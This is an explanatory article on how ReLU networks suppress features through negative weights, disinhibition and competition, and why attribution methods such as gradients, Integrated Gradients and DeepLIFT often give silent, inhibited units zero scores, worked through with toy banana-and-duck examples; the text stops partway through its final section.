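# How neural networks suppress a feature, and why attribution methods often miss it

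## Features, ReLU units and attribution scores

An artificial neural network for recognising images is a stack of layers, each made of simple units that do arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. During training, the units come to respond to particular properties of a picture, called features, such as edges and curves in the early layers and ears, wheels or dog heads in the later ones. Most researchers who study the inner workings of networks have asked what activates a feature. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) ask what makes an image *not* activate one. Their example is a "banana" feature and a duck's bill. The bill may be yellow and curved too, but if the feature responded to bills, the rest of the network could not use it as a sign of bananas. Often the feature stays inactive because a negative contribution cancels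 the positive ones. Several standard tools for explaining networks report such negative contributions badly or leave them out.

### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit of its own. They lean towards the last but admit that it is slightly circular. To study suppression, it is enough to define a feature more loosely, as a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activations, responds to. A direction is a weighted mix of units. If one unit has the value 5 and another has the value 10, a direction that weights them by 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.

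In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that features in this sense are the basic parts of a network and that people can study them one at a time. They call the claim speculative and say that researchers disagree about it. They also describe units that fit no single description, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

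One proposed explanation for such mixed units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

### The arithmetic of one unit

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation. Take an invented banana unit with three inputs, which measure how much yellow, how much curved outline and how much feather texture a patch of the picture contains. Let the weights be 2, 3 and −4, and the bias −1. The pre-activation z is then

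z = 2 × yellow + 3 × curve − 4 × feathers − 1

For a ripe banana, yellow and curve are 1 and feathers is 0, so z is 4. The unit then applies a nonlinearity to z. In the networks most relevant here, this is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the activation, which for the banana is also 4.

A contribution excites a unit if it raises the pre-activation, like the +2 from yellow, and inhibits the unit if it lowers the pre-activation, like the −8 from feathers at a level of 2. The sign of a contribution depends on both the weight and the incoming value. Values from an earlier ReLU are never negative, so between two ReLU layers a positive weight can only excite and a negative weight can only inhibit. Olah and colleagues read the weights of InceptionV1 this way.

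| Patch of the picture | Yellow | Curve | Feathers | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Duck's bill with feathers around it | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Grey pigeon | 0 | 0 | 2 | −9 | 0 |

The unit outputs 0 for the duck, the wall and the pigeon, but for different reasons. Nothing about the wall excites it. The duck's bill excites it as much as the banana does, and without the negative weight the unit would output 4 for both. Inhibition changes the unit's output only for the duck, and the ReLU removes the difference between the three cases before the output reaches any later layer.

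Real units show the same spread of values below zero. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at one orientation. Across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the unit's mean pre-activation is about −200, and it fires on only 11% of images. Images that leave the pre-activation near zero tend to contain straight lines or no arcs at all. The most negative values come from images that contain a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

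### Attribution scores and saliency maps

An attribution score is a number that represents how much one input or internal unit contributed to a chosen output. A doctor can better judge a network's diagnosis from a medical scan if they know which part of the scan led to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives this as one use of attribution, along with finding faults in a model and extracting rules from it.

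For a picture, each pixel typically gets one score, and a heatmap of the scores is called a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed each map with a single backward pass through a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object. It then used the maps to locate objects, although the classifier's training data did not include their locations. These maps show the size of each score but not its sign. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes signed maps, in which red marks inputs that raise the output and blue marks inputs that suppress it.

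The standard terms are easiest to learn on a model too simple to cause trouble:

y = 2a − b

Let a be 3 and b be 4, so that y is 2. Here a excites and b inhibits.

The gradient is the list of rates at which y changes as each input changes, with the others held fixed. The rate is 2 for a and −1 for b, whatever values a and b have. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the input's value, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 for a and −1 × 4 = −4 for b. The score for b has the right sign and size for its inhibition, because setting b to zero raises y by 4, from 2 to 6.

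The gradient and gradient times input can rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments whose combined value after ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. An investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is nearly ten times as large for the second investment, which tells the investor where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input attributes 105,000 dollars of the final sum to the first investment and 10,000 to the second, which shows where the money came from. Questions about suppression are mostly of this second kind, because they concern how much something in the picture has suppressed a feature compared with the same picture without it.

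The baseline defines what "without it" means. It is a reference input that stands for the absence of everything of interest, often an entirely black image when the inputs are pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. In the linear model the obvious baseline is a = 0, b = 0, where y is 0. The scores of 6 and −4 add up to 2, the whole change in y from the baseline, and this property is called completeness. If the model had a bias, say y = 2a − b + 5, the scores would still add up to 2, the change from the baseline, though y itself would be 7.

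The scores depend on the baseline even here. From a baseline of a = 1, b = 1, where y is 1, the scores become 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and −1 × (4 − 1) = −3, which add up to the change in y, now 1. If b is already 4 in the baseline, its score is zero. That score is correct because b has not changed, but it doesn't mean that b has no effect in the model.

Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, three more elaborate backward-pass methods and occlusion all give the same scores when the model is linear. Occlusion sets one input at a time to zero and records the change in the output. They also proved that linear models are the only ones where the scores of every group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group. Their intuition is that a single number per input cannot capture how inputs interact.

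In a ReLU network, a unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a bias. Multiplying each activation by its weight therefore gives an attribution that hardly anyone disputes. Cammarata and colleagues used this product to see which units in the layer below had excited their curve detector and which had inhibited it. Attribution methods start to differ when they have to pass a score back through a ReLU, which is nonlinear.

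### Describing features by what excites them

Feature visualization starts from a unit and looks for pictures to which it responds, whereas attribution starts from a given picture. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes two ways to find such pictures. One is to search a collection of photographs for those that give the highest values. The other is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the value is high. Both methods find a feature's most exciting images, which give it its highest pre-activation, while its most inhibiting images give it its lowest.

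Interpretability research has focused almost entirely on images that excite a feature. *Feature Visualization* mentions the possibility of generating "a very negative example as well", but only as an aside in a discussion of variety. Hamblin and colleagues find the same reliance on exciting images in nearly every interpretability method. They describe a saliency map as picking out the small exciting part of a larger picture. Even researchers who trace how a network builds one feature out of others usually illustrate each component feature with the pictures that excite it most.

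The resulting explanations describe a unit by the parts it combines, such as legs, ears and eyes for a rabbit detector, or curves for an eye detector. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, call such explanations fundamentally incomplete, since about half the weights in a typical network are negative. That proportion does not show what the negative weights are for, but it does mean that a list of parts leaves a large share of the network unexplained. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, similarly object that attribution can highlight only what is in the image, and that maximization produces images without the features that would suppress the unit.

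Looking at the most inhibiting images works well enough for the curve detector, because they show curves at the wrong orientation. The invented banana unit shows why this approach may not work in general. The pigeon has the lowest value in the table, but it looks nothing like a banana, so the unit would have been inactive even without inhibition. The duck is the only case where the negative weight stops the unit from activating, but its value is in the middle of the range, so it would appear in neither the most activating nor the most inhibiting images.

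### Three separate questions

Claims about suppression tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

A unit may stay inactive for ducks because nothing in a duck excites it, just as nothing in the wall excited the banana unit, so inactivity alone doesn't show active inhibition. Showing inhibition requires either finding excitation that something else cancels, or adding the supposed inhibitor to a picture that already excites the unit and seeing the unit's value fall. Hesse and colleagues used the second method, adding small image patches. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, they found a statistically significant effect in 2,036 of the 2,048 channels (a channel is one unit repeated across positions in the picture) of the final layer before the classifier's output.

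Whether an attribution method shows suppression depends partly on its formula and partly on the picture. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say that two inputs conflict when one at least partly reverses the effect of the other. In a linear model, conflicting inputs make contributions of opposite sign, like the 6 and −4 above, and the scores show this. In multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of plain fully connected layers, they found that on average 49% of units take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. The picture matters because a feature has to be present to receive a negative score. A photograph of a banana contains no feathers, so even a faultless formula gives feathers a score of zero. The negative weight becomes visible only on a picture that contains feathers.

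Hamblin and colleagues tested whether what the method shows means anything to people, using 48 participants and 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1. Each participant saw six images that strongly excite a feature, then picked from nine others the one that excites it most and the one that inhibits it most. Participants found the exciting image well in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, the inhibiting image is roughly the exciting image with its colours reversed, while in the other two layers the two kinds of image seem to have no visible relation.

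Superposition, in which features share directions, makes attribution scores even harder to interpret. A network may need negative weights just to cancel the interference between these features. Hamblin and colleagues showed in small networks that this can give a feature large positive and negative scores from inputs unrelated to it. The scores are then arithmetically correct, but a person who searches the picture for what suppressed the feature will be looking for something that isn't there.

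## How a ReLU unit is suppressed and why the effect is one-sided

Suppression is easiest to follow in a unit with two inputs and no bias. Let c measure how much of a curved yellow shape a patch of the picture contains, let e measure how much of a duck's eye it contains, and let the unit compute

y = ReLU(2c − 3e)

Four pictures cover the cases that matter. The last column gives the output that the unit would have if its negative weight were zero.

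| Picture | c | e | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation | Output | Output without the negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Duck's bill, with the eye in view | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eye alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only for the duck. The eye contributes −3 to the pre-activation whether or not the picture has a bill, but it changes the output only when there is a bill. It then lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the ReLU turns the resulting −1 into zero.

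The same holds for any ReLU unit. Let P be the output the unit would have without inhibition, and N the total inhibition. The output is max(P − N, 0), so inhibition lowers it by the smaller of N and P. Inhibition therefore has no effect when P is zero, and increasing N beyond P has no further effect. P includes any bias. The three-input banana unit described earlier had a bias of −1, so the duck's bill gave it a P of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and the feathers lowered its output by only 4 although they contributed −8.

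As the eye gradually comes into view while c stays at 1, the output falls from 2 to 1 when e reaches 1/3 and to 0 when e reaches 2/3. As e increases further, the output stays flat at 0 and its gradient is zero, which causes problems for many attribution formulas.

Excitation has no such ceiling. With no eye in the picture, each extra unit of c adds 2 to the output, however large c already is. With e at 1, though, excitation has no effect until c passes 1.5. Inhibition therefore also raises the threshold for excitation, so the surplus inhibition can still matter. A weight of −4 on the eye would leave all four outputs in the table unchanged, but with e at 1 it would keep the output at zero for yellow curves up to a strength of 2 instead of 1.5.

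Hamblin and colleagues argue that negative weights serve to correct a feature's response to images on which it would otherwise respond wrongly. The weights cannot be there to make the feature return very negative values, because the ReLU discards the size of a negative value. They call an image that strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same feature at once a maximally tense image, and the duck's bill is a small example. One unit they examined in InceptionV1 is most inhibited by images of smooth, low-frequency patterns. On their account, its negative weights matter when an image mixes such patterns with something that excites the unit, because they then keep its activation moderate, so it would be a mistake to read the unit as a detector of "not smooth".

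### Encoding an absence

A unit that fires for yellow curves unless there is an eye nearby carries information about something that is missing. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence. In their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a particular input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the unit's activation:

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

Here f is the unit's activation, x is the rest of the input, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent. A concept can be any set of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way, even if people have no word for it.

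A claim that a ReLU unit encodes an absence is incomplete unless it names both the context and the value measured. The banana unit encodes the absence of eyes in the context of a yellow curve, because adding the eye lowers the output from 2 to 0. On a blank picture, the same unit does not meet the definition, since the output is 0 with or without the eye. It would meet the definition there if f stood for the pre-activation, which falls from 0 to −3. Hesse and colleagues use pre-activations when they look for the most inhibiting images and when they extend the definition from single units to directions.

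The definition also assumes that a feature can be removed from an image without putting anything in its place. Removing a duck's eye from a photograph means filling the space with something else, which may have its own effect on the unit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their experiments as approximations to the ideal comparison.

They prove that networks can encode absences by constructing a unit that does. They assume that the units in the layer below respond to the presence of concepts, since a unit there that encoded an absence would already prove the claim. The new unit needs a negative weight from the unit that detects the concept whose absence it encodes. It also needs a positive potential, meaning some excitation or bias that makes it fire when nothing inhibits it. Without that potential, the unit would be silent whether or not the concept was present, like the banana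 unit on a blank picture.

In the banana unit, another concept supplies the potential, and the unit computes roughly "yellow curve and no eye". The bias can also supply the potential. The unit ReLU(1 − e) outputs 1 for every picture without an eye, including a blank one, and 0 for every picture with a full eye. The images that excite it most may have nothing in common except that they lack eyes. Hesse and colleagues also describe a potential that comes from averaging over the layer below. If a unit gives a weight of 0.1 to each of twenty units, and an ordinary photograph brings ten of them to 1, the unit's potential is 1 and depends very little on which ten are active.

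These sources differ in reliability. A bias does not depend on the input, whereas a potential from averaging, or from features that are nearly always present, shrinks when few units in the layer below are active. Hesse and colleagues expect this to matter little for natural images, which activate many units, and more for mostly empty data tables. They add that such tables may record absences explicitly, so a network would have less need to infer them.

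### Inhibiting an inhibitor

The eye detector may itself have inhibitory inputs. An input that silences the eye detector can raise the banana unit's activation without connecting to the banana unit directly, an effect called disinhibition.

Ripe bananas have brown spots, and a round one may look like an eye. Let r measure a dark round spot and s the speckled texture of ripe peel, and let the eye detector compute

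e = ReLU(r − s)

For a yellow curve with a dark spot and no speckling, c and r are 1 and s is 0. Then e is 1 and the banana unit outputs 0, which is right for a duck. If s is also 1, e falls to 0 and the banana unit outputs 2. As s increases from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0 until s reaches 1/3, then rises to 2 at a rate of 3 per unit of s. This rate is the product of the two negative weights, −1 and −3.

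Disinhibition is one-sided at both units. The speckling has an effect only if a dark spot has activated the eye detector and a yellow curve excites the banana unit. Even then, it cannot raise the output above 2, because it only removes inhibition.

With nonlinearities that never decrease, such as the ReLU, a path through the network with an even number of negative weights can only excite the feature, and a path with an odd number can only inhibit it. A negative weight therefore does not always mean that the input at the start of the path suppresses the feature.

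Disinhibition also gives a network response curves that direct excitation cannot. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, studied networks whose output never falls when an input rises. The usual way to guarantee this is to forbid negative weights, but a ReLU network without negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. The response to speckling above rises and then levels off, so it is not convex.

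Sartor and colleagues proved that the opposite restriction works better. A ReLU network can approximate any increasing function if every weight is zero or negative and the number of layers is even and at least four. Every path from input to output in such a network has an even number of negative weights, so the network works only by disinhibition, though they do not use that word. The proof combines functions that are flat on opposite sides. A ReLU is flat for low inputs. Two layers of negative weights with a ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers of positive weights with min(z, 0) between them, and min(z, 0) is flat for high inputs. Combining the two functions produces a ramp with a flat stretch at each end, like the response to speckling, and larger weights make the ramp as steep as a step. A network can approximate any increasing function by combining enough of these steps.

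Sartor and colleagues also point out that if all the biases in such a network start at zero and the inputs are positive, every unit in the first layer receives only inhibition and outputs zero, so training cannot start. The biases have to supply a positive potential first.

### What networks cannot compute without negative weights

A network with an even number of negative weights on every path still cannot lower its output when an input rises. Many tasks require a network to do this. In *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a deer that has to avoid poisonous leaves. The poisonous leaves are green and straight in one season, and red and curved in another. Green curved leaves and red straight leaves are safe. If the first input is 1 for red and the second is 1 for curved, a leaf is safe when exactly one input is 1. This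 function is called exclusive or (XOR).

Wang and colleagues prove that feedforward networks are not universal approximators if every weight is zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, as is the case for ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The biases may take any value. There are continuous functions that no such network can approximate arbitrarily closely, whatever its size and depth. Their counterexample is XOR.

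The proof rests on order. Take two inputs x and x′ such that no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of x′. For one unit in the first layer, the difference between the two pre-activations is

Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

The bias has dropped out, since it is the same in both. Each weight is at least zero and each difference is at most zero, so the sum is at most zero, and the pre-activation for x is no larger than the one for x′. A non-decreasing activation function keeps that order. The next layer then starts from activations in the same order, and the argument repeats up to the output. For a network F without negative weights it follows that

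F(0, 0) ≤ F(1, 0) ≤ F(1, 1)

XOR is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). The network cannot give (1, 0) a higher value than (1, 1), so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them.

A single negative weight is enough to repair this. Wang and colleagues show it by flipping one outgoing weight in a network with three hidden units. A version with two hidden units is

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

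The first hidden unit is active when either input is on, and the second only when both are. For (1, 1), the two terms are 2 and −2, which cancel. Hamblin and colleagues found this pattern of excitation and inhibition in a small network they trained on XOR.

The result extends beyond fully connected networks. Convolution is a kind of matrix multiplication, and max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, preserves order. Extra units that copy a value forward can replace a skip connection, giving an equivalent ordinary network. Wang and colleagues also show that a network without negative weights cannot separate a class from the others if it occupies a closed region of the input space. If its only input were brightness, for example, such a network could not pick out patches of medium brightness while rejecting both darker and brighter ones.

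The duck example is even simpler than XOR. The banana unit's output falls from 2 for (1, 0) to 0 for (1, 1), which violates the order. By the same proof, no network without negative weights can compute any feature that turns off when something is added to the input.

However, this depends on how the input represents the world. Suppose the network also received n = 1 − e, which measures the absence of eyes in the patch. The unit ReLU(2c + 3n − 3) has only positive weights, yet it gives the same output as the banana unit for every picture. The negative sign is now in the calculation of n, which happens before the network receives its input. The theorem shows that the reversal has to happen somewhere, but it doesn't determine the layer.

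ReLU networks without negative weights cannot closely approximate even some functions that never decrease as their inputs grow. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, prove this using convexity. The ReLU is convex, and sums of convex functions with positive weights are convex, so the network is convex. The square root is not convex, because it flattens as its input grows, and every such network misses it by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. A ReLU network therefore needs negative weights to represent a feature whose response levels off as evidence accumulates. For example, when x is positive, min(x, 1) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where the second unit cancels the growth of the first once x exceeds 1.

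Negative weights may also be useful to a network whose output never has to fall as an input rises, because they can reduce the number of units it needs. Mikulincer and Reichman consider threshold units, which output 1 when the pre-activation is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A four-layer network of these units can approximate every continuous increasing function without negative weights. But for some of these functions, the number of units needed without negative weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while a network with weights of both signs needs only polynomially many.

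### Suppression through competition

Jellyfish can suppress a response without negative connections. Wang and colleagues mention that the connections between jellyfish neurons are exclusively excitatory, but the animals swim slowly while feeding and escape with fast, strong contractions when something hits them. They do this by changing the electrical properties of the cells. Artificial networks also have other ways to suppress a response, most of which make units compete.

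The softmax at the end of a classifier turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With a score of 2 for "banana" and 0 for "duck", and no other classes, the probability of "banana" is 0.88. If the banana score stays at 2 while the duck score rises to 3, the probability of "banana" falls to 0.27, and at a duck score of 6 it is 0.02. Hamblin and colleagues name the softmax as a mechanism of suppression separate from negative weights, since a high score for one class is enough to lower the probability of every other class.

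A softmax output has only part of this asymmetry. A probability cannot fall below zero, so after the duck score has overtaken the banana score, each further point still lowers the banana probability, but by less than the one before. The effect does not fade on the logarithmic scale normally used in training, because once the duck score is well ahead, each further point lowers the logarithm of the banana probability by about 1. A class also has no inactive state. When both scores are 0, the banana probability is 0.5, and raising the duck score lowers it even if nothing in the picture suggests a banana.

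A similar competition can take place inside a network. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced a language model's usual activation function with one that multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax share of the layer. Pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the two strong units almost completely suppress the weak ones. Four equal values of 1 become 1/4 each. The change was meant to discourage the network from spreading a feature across many units.

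Elhage and colleagues found that this reduced performance, and that an extra layer normalisation, which rescales the whole layer to a standard spread, restored it. But the rescaling also undoes some of the suppression. The softmax divides every unit by the same sum, and layer normalisation cancels any common factor, so the sum does not affect what later layers receive. Strong units still gain relative to weak ones, but a pattern that the softmax shrank as a whole returns to full size. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the network uses this to keep some features in superposition. Low activations before a normalisation are therefore weak evidence of suppression.

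Normalisation can itself suppress a unit. Hesse and colleagues describe how a network could encode an absence with only positive weights, by having the unwanted concept excite every unit in the layer except the one to be suppressed. Layer normalisation subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For example, if a layer has a banana detector at 2 and two other units at 1, normalisation changes these values to about 1.4, −0.7 and −0.7. If a duck's eye adds 2 to each of the other units, the values are 2, 3 and 3 before normalisation and about −1.4, 0.7 and 0.7 after it. The banana unit has gone from the highest value to the lowest without receiving any inhibition. Because normalised values can be negative, the effect is no longer one-sided unless a ReLU comes next.

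Top-k activation keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes suppression even more asymmetric than with a ReLU. If k is 1 and a banana unit is at 2, a duck unit has no effect on it while rising from 0 to just below 2. Once the duck unit passes 2, the banana unit drops to zero, and raising the duck unit more has no further effect on it.

Researchers use top-k activation in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express another network's activations as combinations of a few features. These features usually take only positive values, so a single feature cannot represent both ends of a scale. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that this splits opposites such as positive and negative sentiment into two unrelated features, or loses one of them. It proposes keeping the k values that are largest in absolute size, whatever their sign. A strongly negative value can then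 be kept, and its size shows how far the feature lies toward the opposite end. It is unclear whether this helps in practice. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the change cut reconstruction error by around 30–40% on synthetic data but increased it on both of the real models tested. A difference in training procedure may explain the conflict with the earlier results.

### Other nonlinearities

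The banana unit's asymmetry comes from the ReLU, not from the unit's weights. The table below shows the same four pre-activations passed through different activation functions.

| Nonlinearity | Banana (2) | Duck's bill (−1) | Eye alone (−3) | Blank (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 below zero | 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.96 | −0.76 | −0.995 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.95 | −0.16 | −0.004 | 0 |

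The leaky ReLU shrinks negative values to a tenth of their size. Inhibition below zero therefore changes the output a tenth as much as inhibition above zero, so the asymmetry is weaker but still present. All four pictures now have different outputs, and a later layer could use a large weight to recover the difference between the eye and the blank. The leaky ReLU never goes flat, and Sartor and colleagues leave open whether their result on disinhibition holds for it.

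Tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. An eye with no bill takes the output from 0 to nearly −1, so inhibition has an effect even when there is no excitation to cancel. That effect is still limited, because tanh flattens out near −1, but excitation is limited in the same way near 1. Hesse and colleagues note that units with tanh or a leaky ReLU can encode an absence without a positive potential, by going negative when the concept appears. Such a unit could just as well signal the presence of a feature with a negative value. Its most exciting and most inhibiting images would then swap roles, and an analyst who did not know this would interpret the unit's sign the wrong way round.

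GELU, which is common in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. For strongly negative values the result is close to zero, much as with a ReLU, but around z = −0.75 it dips to about −0.17. The mildly inhibited duck's bill therefore produces an output further from zero than the strongly inhibited eye does. With GELU, the effect is one-sided only when inhibition is strong.

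GELU decreases over part of its range because of the dip, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not cover it. A GELU network can compute XOR using only positive weights. Let u = GELU(0.625(a + b) − 1.5) and v = GELU(10u). Then v is about −0.08 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and about −0.16 when both or neither are. Multiplying v by another positive weight and adding a bias turns these values into 1 and 0.

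*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) provides some evidence that trained models use the negative side. In language models with smooth activation functions such as GELU, the experimenters set only the negative pre-activations to zero in a small group of units whose outputs have an unusual distribution. The models became markedly worse at grammar tests. Doing the same to many more of the other units left grammatical performance largely intact. So losing negative values matters a great deal for a few units, but the ReLU may still be a fair approximation for most others.

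Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply a plain weighted sum by a gate value passed through Swish, a function much like GELU. The product is the activation, and the unit adds its output vector, multiplied by this activation, to the model's running state. With a gate value of 2, Swish gives 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 if the weighted sum is 1 and −1.76 if it is −1. The gate keeps most of the ReLU's asymmetry, since a strongly negative gate value brings the activation close to zero whatever the weighted sum is. The weighted sum is symmetric, so a negative sum makes the unit subtract its output vector instead of adding it.

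Weakly negative gate values complicate this further because they let a small signal through with its sign reversed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a unit in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B that mostly makes the word "again" less likely. When "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", the gate value is slightly below zero and the weighted sum is positive, so the activation is negative and the unit makes "again" more likely. Gerstner and Schütze believe this is the first demonstration of negative Swish values playing an important part in a transformer. It is one unit from a set they chose because they expected it to be interpretable, and they offer their reading as a possible one.

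### What the proofs leave open

Most of the results above are about what networks can represent. Wang and colleagues explicitly set learning aside and ask only what a network could compute with unlimited resources. Hesse and colleagues prove with one hand-built example that a unit can encode an absence. Neither result shows how many units in a trained network work this way.

The theorem on negative weights does not explain why a trained network has many of them, since one negative weight in the right place lets a network compute XOR. Some negative weights may suppress features on misleading inputs, as in the banana unit. Others may be part of a disinhibiting path, level off a response, or cancel interference from superposition. Even a large negative weight does not change the unit's output on the data if its input is never active at the same time as something that excites the unit. Telling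 these cases apart requires activations from real images as well as the weights.

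## What attribution formulas return when a feature is suppressed

Dejl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single unit from an imagined diagnostic system. Let a be 1 if a patient has chest pain, and let b be 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. The unit's output stands for the risk of a heart attack:

y = ReLU(0.9a − b)

A patient with both symptoms has a pre-activation of −0.1 and an output of 0. The baseline is a patient with neither symptom, whose output is also 0. The output is 0.9 with chest pain alone and 0 with b alone. So b has lowered this patient's output from 0.9 to 0, and a useful attribution score for b would be negative.

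### Scores for a silent unit

The gradient at a = b = 1 is zero for both inputs because the pre-activation is negative and the ReLU is flat there. Gradient times input is therefore also zero for both.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, is meant to get around flat regions. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

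IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the line passes through the points a = b = α, where the pre-activation is 0.9α − α = −0.1α. This is negative for every α above 0, so the average gradient is zero and both inputs score 0. If the baseline is all zeros, the inputs to any silent ReLU unit without a bias also score 0, because scaling them all down by the same factor doesn't change the sign of the pre-activation.

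DeepLIFT uses differences instead of gradients. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) compare each unit's value with its value on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. Their Rescale rule passes contributions through a nonlinearity by multiplying them by Δy/Δz, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its pre-activation. Here Δz is −0.1 and Δy is 0, so the multiplier is 0, and the contributions of 0.9 from a and −1 from b both become 0.

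Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. Adding a first raises the output by 0.9, and adding b then lowers it by 0.9. If b is added first, neither input changes the output. The averages are 0.45 for a and −0.45 for b. SHAP, a widely used family of methods from Lundberg and Lee, estimates scores of this kind. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of inputs, so these methods usually have to sample.

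DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass. It puts all the positive contributions to the pre-activation in one group, Δz⁺, and all the negative ones in another, Δz⁻. With a reference pre-activation of 0, the two groups receive

Δy⁺ = ½[f(Δz⁺) − f(0)] + ½[f(Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(Δz⁻) − f(0)] + ½[f(Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(Δz⁺)]

where f is the ReLU. With Δz⁺ = 0.9 and Δz⁻ = −1, these come to ½(0.9) + ½(0) = 0.45 and ½(0) + ½(−0.9) = −0.45. Each group has only one member, so the rule gives exactly the Shapley values.

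With occlusion, a scores 0 because the output stays at 0 when a is removed. Removing b would raise the output to 0.9, so b scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

The table compares these results with those for ReLU(2a − b), a unit that stays active despite some inhibition, also at a = b = 1.

| Method | a in ReLU(0.9a − b) | b in ReLU(0.9a − b) | a in ReLU(2a − b) | b in ReLU(2a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
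| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | −1 |

Every method in the table gives b a negative score while the unit fires. Gradient-based methods can therefore show inhibition, but only until it silences the unit.

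Gradient times input changes abruptly when a ReLU turns on. Dejl and colleagues take the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ = 1 and move x₂ from −1.01 to −0.99. The output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but gradient times input for x₁ and x₂ jumps from 0 and 0 to 1 and −0.99. Their Shapley values change only slightly, from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.505 and −0.495.

### Why completeness does not help, and when the baseline does

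For the patient with both symptoms, two scores of zero satisfy completeness because the output is the same as at the baseline. Occlusion violates completeness because its scores add up to −0.9 rather than zero, but it is the method that gives the actual effect of b.

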